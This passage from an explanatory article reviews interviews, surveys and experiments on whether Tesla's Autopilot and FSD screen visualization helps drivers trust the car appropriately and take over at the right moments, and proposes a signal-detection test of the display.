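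Some drivers also checked the car's messages against what happened next. One said that Autopilot would indicate, presumably on the screen, that it was changing into a faster lane before that lane looked any faster. About ten seconds later, the lane would be moving faster. This happened so often that the driver ruled out coincidence. The driver may have remembered the successes better than the misses, but anyone in the car could check such a prediction within seconds.

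Other drivers wanted explanations of the car's decisions. One suggested that the car could label a decision as object avoidance, and another felt that it was sometimes "an opaque black box". A picture of the surroundings doesn't explain a decision. If the car brakes suddenly with ten objects on the screen, the driver has to guess which one it is braking for, unless the display highlights it.

Some drivers also found the visualization demanding to look at and distracting. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker do not say how many, or whether any of them stopped looking at it.

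*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues more confidently for the display, saying that FSD builds trust and reduces anxiety by showing the car's next action in advance, although communicating this well still needs significant research. The interviews partly support the argument, but reducing a driver's anxiety improves safety only if the car's next action is correct.

### Taking over because something was missing

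Nordhoff and De Winter sorted the reasons why drivers took over, or the system switched itself off, into more than 30 categories, from tiredness to other people's road rage. None of the categories concerns the display, although a reason needed only five mentions to get its own category. However, two drivers described objects or roads that the screen did not show.

One driver interviewed was using FSD Beta when a passenger pointed out an object in the road. The driver hadn't noticed it and had to take over to avoid hitting it. The driver showed the interviewer a video of the drive, in which the display showed nothing where the object was. The missing icon could not have alerted the driver, who had not seen the object and so had no reason to expect an icon.

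The same driver described turning into a shopping area where the road split into two unmarked lanes. The display couldn't represent this layout, and the car was "turning right into nothing", so the driver took over. Of the takeovers described in the interviews, this one comes closest to being prompted by the display, but the driver could also see through the windscreen that there was no car park where the car was heading.

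The other driver had stopped while a train passed at a rural railway crossing that had a stop sign but no gates or lights. The driver turned on FSD Beta while waiting, and the screen showed the train as a line of lorries. Then the visualization disappeared and the car began to accelerate towards the train. The driver braked as soon as the car moved.

This is the strongest case in the interviews for treating a vanishing icon as a warning. The order of events suggests that the car was waiting for the "lorries" until the software dropped them from its list of objects and treated the road as clear. But the driver braked because the car accelerated. The account leaves out how long the screen was empty beforehand, and half a second would have been almost no warning. It also doesn't show how often vehicles vanished from the display without the car moving.

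Other drivers anticipated mistakes by watching the road. One was waiting to turn right with FSD Beta on when they saw a woman waiting to cross, and watched her because they expected the car to turn towards her. The driver said it did when the light turned green. An icon of the woman on the screen would have been correct but would not have helped the driver.

One driver could never tell whether the car would brake in time for slowing traffic, and braked first about 80% of the time despite being fairly sure that the car would have stopped. The path drawn on the display might have helped, since FSD Beta's blue line already faded at the point where the car planned to stop, but the driver doesn't mention using it.

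Drivers also looked for explanations afterwards. FSD Beta once swerved so hard that it pulled the arm of the driver from the railway crossing off the armrest. The driver saved the dashcam video and searched it for a person or animal they might have missed, but found nothing. The video couldn't show whether the car had swerved for a phantom object on the screen.

### Relaxing because nothing seemed wrong

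Nordhoff and colleagues found that 46 of the 103 drivers described complacency with Autopilot, such as taking their eyes off the road, and 63 described driving with one hand. Those quoted about looking away said they did it because of Autopilot's track record, because they knew the road well, or because it was empty. One looked away for a couple of minutes at a time, but only on a straight road with a long view ahead. Another claimed to have driven 44 miles without looking up. None of them mentioned the display, and a driver reading email isn't checking it for missing objects.

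One driver was talking to someone when a giant block of Styrofoam appeared in front of the car, and the car ran over it. The driver concluded that the car hadn't seen the block, but didn't say whether it was on the screen.

FSD Beta had the opposite effect on attention, even though it drew more objects than ordinary Autopilot. Twenty-five drivers said it increased their workload, and 19 said it made driving more stressful. One reported taking over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Fewer than half as many drivers trusted FSD Beta as trusted Autopilot, so trust seems to have depended much more on how the car had performed than on how much detail its screen showed. Most of the drivers had used both systems, so a difference in personality is unlikely to explain the gap.

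That comparison may not hold for FSD today. In 2022 the car's frequent mistakes constantly reminded drivers to watch the road. When mistakes are rare, drivers get few such reminders, and a complete and convincing visualization might reassure them more, though none of these interviews can test that.

Drivers may also trust the car to handle things that its screen has never shown. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) lent ten commuters in Iowa a Model S 75D with an early version of Enhanced Autopilot for a working week each. All ten had adaptive cruise control in their own cars, and none had used Autopilot. After two training sessions, they used it on the highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City, probably before 2020. Nine of them then answered questions about what the car would do in various situations.

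Salehi and colleagues found that eight of the nine participants knew they shouldn't use the system on an icy road. But only two knew the car would not respond to roundabouts, junctions or red lights, and five thought it would stop for a red light. The researchers did not measure trust with a rating scale or report anything about the visualization. Their only related point is that a car should make it obvious when the automation switches off.

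Teslas with that hardware could not yet draw traffic lights. An observant driver in town might have noticed that they were missing from the screen and suspected a limit in Autopilot, but the participants used Autopilot only on a divided highway with no traffic lights. A driver can watch the display show highway traffic correctly for a week without learning how the car will behave at a junction.

### Enthusiasts and their memories

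The respondents were unusually interested in their cars. In Dikmen's survey, 79% of Autopilot users had read the manual or release notes to learn about the Autopilot update, and 74% had used online forums. Such owners are more likely than a typical buyer to know which objects their car can draw, so the studies probably overestimate how well most people interpret the display. Dikmen also notes that almost everyone in the survey was still using the systems, so it provides little information about owners who stopped using them after a bad experience.

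The accounts also depend on memory. A driver who has come to trust Autopilot may remember being warier at the start than they were, which would exaggerate the rise in trust that Dikmen found. Some quotations in the interview papers also join sentences that a driver said at different points in the conversation. At the railway crossing, a great deal depends on whether the picture vanished before the car moved or at the same moment, and readers can't tell which from an edited recollection.

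Every driver in these studies used software that Tesla has since replaced, and none had Reality View or the end-to-end version of FSD. Their comments on why people trust a car may still be true, but their descriptions of how well the display matched the driving may no longer apply.

Suryana and colleagues recommend supplementing drivers' reports with data from their cars. This data would show when a driver braked, but not whether she had just noticed that an icon was missing. To find that out, researchers would need to record the road, the screen and the driver's eyes at the same time. The driver who nearly hit the object in the road had already posted a video that shows the display. Researchers could start with recordings like this one, although owners are more likely to post drives where something went wrong.

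## What experiments on similar displays found about reliance

Interviews show what owners remember about the display, but not whether it helps them take over at the right moments. To test that, researchers have to compare drivers with and without a display, both when the car is about to fail and when it is driving correctly. Few experiments come close to this. Most experiments asked participants how much they trusted a car after watching its display, and many treated them as passengers with no duty to intervene.

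### Measuring whether drivers take over at the right time

The hit rate, H, is the share of impending failures in which the driver takes over in time. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe moments in which the driver takes over anyway. A good supervisor has a high H and a low F. Neither rate is enough to judge a driver by itself, because always taking over would bring H to 100% and never taking over would bring F to zero.

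Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation higher, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A driver with an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.16 therefore has a d′ of about 2. If she takes over equally often whether or not the car is about to fail, her d′ is 0.

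The formula assumes that the driver's sense of danger varies from moment to moment and is higher, on average, before a failure. She takes over when it passes some threshold. Sensitivity measures how much higher her sense of danger is before a failure than at other times, regardless of her threshold. In this invented example, the display changes her threshold but has almost no effect on her sensitivity.

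| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 |
| With the display | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −1.04 | 1.04 |

With the display, the driver makes half as many needless takeovers. She would probably say the drive was more relaxing and that she trusted the car more. But she is no better at telling when the car is about to fail, and she misses 20 more failures in every 100. If the display had halved her needless takeovers while she still caught 70 failures in 100, her d′ would have risen to 1.56. Her answers to a questionnaire about trust could be the same in both cases.

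A high d′ doesn't guarantee safety either. In the earlier missing-icon example, a driver who took over at every missing icon and at no other time would have a d′ of 2.3 but would still miss half the failures. Good calibration also requires a sensible threshold for taking over. For a supervisor, it should be low, because missing a failure is worse than taking over unnecessarily.

### A miniature world for passengers

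*Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, 2017) tested the display that looked most like Tesla's. It showed a miniature world of roads and vehicles based on the one in Teslas, with added graphics for city driving, such as junctions. Thirty people, with an average age of 26, sat in a Volkswagen Passat in a garage while a projector filled the view through the windscreen with video of a city drive. Each took three seven-minute rides. On one, the miniature world floated above the bonnet. On another, an animated chauffeur looked towards hazards. The remaining ride had only the car's turn indicators.

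Right after each ride, participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.9 for the miniature world, 2.7 for the chauffeur and 2.4 for the indicators, differences small enough to be due to chance. When participants compared the displays after all three rides, they clearly trusted the miniature world more than the indicators. Eighteen of the 30 wanted the miniature world in their own car. Haeuslschmid and colleagues think that people needed to experience all the displays before they could judge them. Participants comparing a detailed display with a pair of arrows may also have guessed which one the researchers expected to do better.

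The team had animated the miniature world to match the videos, so it didn't flicker from detection errors, and participants could not take over. The result suggests that a display like Tesla's can make people feel safer when it is accurate and the car is driving well, which is when a supervisor has least to do. Even under those conditions, some participants felt safer with a display that showed the car had interpreted the situation correctly, while others felt safer with no display.

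In *To See or Not To See*, published the year before, Ekman, Johansson and Sochor tested three displays that gave different amounts of detail about the objects a car had supposedly recognised. A person was secretly driving the car, a method known as "Wizard of Oz". Showing recognised objects could raise trust, and people preferred a moderate amount of feedback. But the study simulated level 3 on the scale that NHTSA then used, at which the person must be available to take control but doesn't have to watch the road all the time. The amount of detail such a person likes may not be the amount a Tesla driver needs to catch a mistake.

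### Better graphics, same driving

*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) describes two online studies, run at Ulm University in Germany, of displays of planned and predicted paths. In the first, 280 people each watched one two-minute video of a simulated city drive. Twelve versions of the video drew the paths in different shapes, some with colour or transparency to show uncertainty, and a thirteenth had no paths. None of the twelve produced significantly more trust than the thirteenth.

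In the second study, 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of a real drive. Some saw the car's own planned path, some saw predicted paths for other vehicles, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. A gradient from blue to red showed how certain each path was. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 among people who saw the car's own path and 3.41 among those who didn't. The difference was small compared with how much individuals varied. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the path would be more trusting about 59% of the time.

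The overlays also raised participants' ratings of the driving, even though every version showed the same drive. Participants rated the car's braking and acceleration an average of 4.88 out of 7 without overlays and 5.83 with both kinds of path. The steering rating rose from 5.14 to 5.98. The team had driven the car manually throughout to free up computing power for recording, and calculated the paths afterwards.

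A Tesla update that changes the graphics but not the driving software could have the same effect. If the steering seems better, an owner may supervise less closely. The experiment can't show whether owners would do this, because its viewers had no controls and nothing to supervise. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether a display helps people calibrate their trust would require measuring how capable the automation is and comparing more and less capable versions. Such a display would raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning*, an earlier online study of 216 people, found signs of overtrust among those shown displays of this kind.

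In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an optimisation program to adapt a display to each person's ratings. The program could change 16 settings, including whether the planned path appeared and how strongly the display highlighted other road users. Seventy-four people took simulated rides on three days in a virtual Tesla Model X that needed no supervision. For a randomly chosen group, the program kept adjusting the display on the second and third days. Others kept their first design, and a few had no display at all.

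In the group with continuing adjustments, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 20. This group trusted the car more overall than the other groups. But the change in trust over time did not differ significantly between the groups, so some of the gap may have existed on the first day, before the groups were treated differently.

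Trust was also one of the program's goals, so higher trust is a weak test of the display. If hiding the predictions about pedestrians made people more comfortable, the program could hide them and score that as an improvement. The study doesn't report that this happened. But a carmaker that tuned its display this way could end up with drivers like the one in the table above, who is calmer and catches fewer failures. The researchers did not measure takeovers, and they warn that changes to the design could affect how people monitor the car.

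### Flicker that could not affect the driving

The displays in these studies were mostly free of mistakes, but Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) deliberately left real ones in theirs for *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*. Fifty people in the United States watched eight-minute videos of commutes through Ulm each morning and evening for three days. A neural network coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. Another predicted whether each pedestrian would cross and showed its prediction as an icon above the person's head.

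Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Participants' sense of safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3, while their ratings of their own awareness of the situation hardly changed. Everyone saw the overlays, so the study can't separate their effect from the effect of six rides in which nothing went wrong. Tesla owners in the interviews also said they relaxed as they covered more miles without incident.

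Twenty-five participants left written comments, and ten of them cited errors in the overlays as a reason for doubt. One said the icon above a single pedestrian changed so often that it was impossible to know whether he was crossing. Others noticed a statue marked as a person and several unmarked people at a bus stop. One reported headaches from the flickering icons, even though the team had reduced the flicker by removing almost identical boxes around the same pedestrian. Jansen and colleagues concluded that participants judged what the car could do directly from the quality of the picture.

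In these videos, that inference was wrong. The team had run the networks on recorded footage, so failing to detect a pedestrian could not have affected how the car braked, and the flicker could not have helped a viewer predict a driving mistake. Tesla owners have better grounds for the inference, because their display and their car at least use the same cameras. But people evidently make it whether or not the picture is connected to the driving, so owners' confidence that flicker means trouble is poor evidence that it does.

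The comments also show why a carmaker might hide flicker. Participants liked vehicle detection best, which the study links to how reliable it seemed, and some wanted the pedestrian icons removed. Jansen and colleagues argue that the display should still show real uncertainty, because people can't adjust their trust to account for mistakes they never see. They also cite earlier work in which a bird's-eye picture of detected vehicles built trust only if people could check it against the road, and showing nonexistent vehicles undermined that trust.

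Jansen and colleagues told participants that the car did all the driving because they wanted to study people who couldn't intervene. One participant wrote that they would have panicked and wanted to know that they could take the wheel at once. A Tesla driver can take the wheel, and unease about a flickering pedestrian on the display might make her brake, but the experiment doesn't show whether she would brake for the right pedestrian.

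### When trust and takeovers move apart

Drivers' trust ratings don't reliably predict whether they will take over. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes an experiment with in-car assistants that gave drivers information about takeover requests. In one condition, drivers received the information only when they asked for it. These drivers complied with fewer takeover requests when the information was accurate 67% of the time than when it was always accurate, but their stated trust did not change.

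A display can also improve how drivers respond while lowering their trust in the automation. In their 2023 paper, Colley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which bars showed drivers how certain the automation was. Drivers with the bars took back control faster but trusted the automation less. In another experiment they describe, drivers who saw a symbol when the system reached its limits had more time left before a collision when they took over, and they trusted the system more.

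Counting takeovers can mislead too. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that when a car shared its awareness of the surroundings, drivers switched off the automation less often and responded just as quickly when they had to take over. That is an improvement if the takeovers they skipped were unnecessary. But the driver in the invented example also took over less often, and some of the takeovers she skipped would have prevented failures. Response times don't show whether this happened, because they leave out cases where the driver never responds.

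Two other experiments measured whether trust changed when it should. In the same thesis as the 2016 owner survey, Dikmen used augmented reality, which places graphics over the driver's view, to show what an automated car could sense. These cues helped drivers adjust their trust better but had no major safety benefit. In 2024, Gao, Chen and colleagues found in *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context* that drivers matched their trust to the risk around them only when a panel showed both what was there and what was likely to happen next.

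Matching trust to risk is closer to calibration than raising trust is, but the places where risk is high are not always the places where the software fails. FSD may handle a crowded junction well and then steer towards the wrong lane on an empty road. A driver whose trust fell only at busy junctions would be watching less closely when FSD made that mistake.

### Failures with no alarm

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied a task much closer to a Tesla driver's. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated Level 2 car. All of them owned a car with driver assistance or said they were familiar with systems such as Autopilot. Each participant met six silent failures, in which the car did not respond to a hazard and gave no warning. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a construction zone, and three involved one that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian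 behind a parked car.

The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 12. One group had no display, one saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, one saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and one saw both. When the car was working properly, the graphics were correct. During a failure, the hazard had no box, or the green line ran straight through it, or both. The missing box and the green line closely resemble a missing object and a drawn path on a Tesla's screen.

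| Measure | Boxes, compared with no display | Path, compared with no display | Both, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation (average 5.2, highest 7) | 0.61 higher | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Trust (average 45.7, highest 91) | No significant difference | 15.5 higher | 20.8 higher |

Showing boxes helped drivers feel aware of what was happening, and showing the car's planned path made them trust the car more. Drivers were less aware with both than with boxes alone, perhaps because they had more to look at.

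Drivers who saw the car's planned path run into pedestrians and roadworks still trusted the car more than drivers who saw no path, although it was equally unreliable for every group. Their higher trust scores are consistent with both overtrust and a reasonable preference for a car that reveals its mistakes in time for the driver to correct them.

The takeover results are weaker evidence that the displays help. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures tabulated, or about 85%. In a direct test, the type of display made no significant difference to this rate. Lighting and visibility mattered much more. Drivers were less likely to take over successfully at night, and they had about a second less to spare when a hazard was hidden at first.

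Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware. Drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over successfully, and each extra point was associated with a takeover about 157 milliseconds earlier. If awareness caused the earlier takeovers, the 0.61-point gain from the boxes would make drivers take over about 96 milliseconds sooner, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.3 metres. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have given higher ratings because they had avoided one.

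The direct test could also have missed a real benefit. With so few drivers in each group, it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, and Wang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They recorded takeovers outside the six events as errors but left them out of the outcomes they analysed. Without the false-alarm rate F, nobody can calculate d′ from the results, and a display that made drivers brake at everything would have appeared beneficial.

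The simulator made missing objects easier to notice than they are in a Tesla. Its graphics were overlaid on the road, so a pedestrian without a box appeared next to others who had one. In a Model 3 or Model Y, the driver has to look away from the road, remember what was there and find it in a smaller picture seen from another angle. Participants had also practised with a silent failure before the test and then faced six more in scenarios of about five minutes each. A Tesla owner may drive for weeks between failures and may have stopped checking by the next one.

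### Warnings that are sometimes wrong

A confidence display could make a supervisor's job easier if it is accurate. Lee and Pitts tested this in 2026 with 20 people in a driving simulator, in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*. The car displayed how confident its system was, sometimes inaccurately. When the displayed confidence matched the system's actual reliability, drivers made more correct decisions about taking over and trusted the system more.

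The sample is small, but this result is among the most useful for Tesla owners because it concerns decisions as well as feelings. It is also relevant because Tesla's display doesn't show how confident the system is. An owner who reads a steady icon as high confidence and a flickering one as low confidence is relying on a measure that Tesla has never shown to be accurate.

People may not notice that a warning is inaccurate. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, an automated car sometimes drifted out of its lane, and notices of reduced confidence varied in how well they matched the need to take over. Participants judged the notices useful and acceptable however well they matched, but their behaviour did depend on the match. When the notices matched poorly and drivers couldn't see why the car was drifting, drivers were least likely to take over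 before a drift began, and some also responded later. Fewer drivers responded late when the notices matched perfectly.

The study attributes this to a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who get false warnings learn to ignore true ones. If flicker has the same effect, owners could keep saying they like the display long after they stop acting on what it shows. Approval ratings, such as the high usefulness score in Dikmen's survey, would not reveal the change.

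Flicker on a Tesla's screen comes with no sound, so as a warning it also depends on the driver looking at it. Shull's *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving* compared three groups in a simulator. One group received three-stage feedback about the automation's confidence through both sound and pictures, another received it through pictures only, and a control group received none. The results suggest that combining sound and pictures may lead to better takeovers than pictures alone or no feedback.

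### How to test Tesla's own display

None of these experiments used Tesla's display. Haeuslschmid and colleagues used an imitation that made no detection errors. Wang and colleagues used graphics on the windscreen, and they write that they know of little research on how information about a car's perception and plans affects takeovers during silent failures. Tesla may have unpublished results, since NHTSA has asked it for any research on how drivers respond.

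Researchers could run a first test without Tesla's help. They would film the road and the screen together in cars using FSD, then choose short clips that end just before the driver had to take over. They would pair each with a clip from a similar place in which the car drove correctly. Participants would sit in a simulator with the road in front of them and the screen where Tesla puts it, and press the brake whenever they wanted to take over.

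Each clip would have three versions: the road alone, the road with the real screen, and the road with a doctored screen on which an artist had drawn every missing object and removed all flicker. If people caught fewer failures with either screen than with the road alone, the picture would be reassuring them regardless of what it showed. If their d′ was higher with the real screen than with the doctored one, the real screen's faults would be helping them notice failures.

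Given the hit and false-alarm rates in the first table, the test would need about 700 decisions on failure clips and 700 on safe clips for each version to measure a difference in d′ to within 0.2 either way. With 100 of each, the margin would be about 0.5, which is too wide to detect most useful improvements. Sixty people could supply the larger number if each watched 35 failure clips and 35 safe ones, divided among the three versions. At 20 seconds a clip, this would take each person less than half an hour. The researchers should recruit more than sixty people, because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other.

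A test in which half the clips end in failure would keep people unusually alert. It could show which screen helps them most, but not how many failures they would catch on an ordinary commute. Researchers would have to study owners in their own cars to measure that. FSD v15 makes this easier because a driver can fill the screen with either Reality View or the map. A computer could choose one at random each day, and the owner would supervise the car as usual.

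The researchers would record the road, the screen, the driver's eyes, the pedals and the steering on one clock, so they could tell whether the driver had time to react to a change on the screen. If a cyclist vanished from the screen a second before she braked, that may have prompted her to brake, but a tenth of a second would be too short. Assessors would then judge which takeovers were necessary by watching the road and the car's movements. They would not see the screen, so a flickering picture could not influence their judgement.

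Those decisions would be difficult, because once a driver brakes, nobody can observe what the car would have done. Suppose she takes over 12 metres from a pedestrian at 50 km/h, before the car has begun to slow. With full braking, the car could still have stopped in about 10 metres. Tesla could help by running the recorded camera images through the same software to see whether it was about to brake. Without Tesla's help, the assessors would have to classify some cases as unclear and check whether the results changed when they counted those cases differently. They would also have to search the recordings for failures that the driver missed, including near misses.

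The road study would take many hours of driving because failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 failures with each screen. At one failure every 50 hours, the rate in the earlier invented example, that means 9,300 hours of driving in total, or about 46 hours from each of 200 owners. Someone who drives for an hour a day could finish in less than seven weeks.
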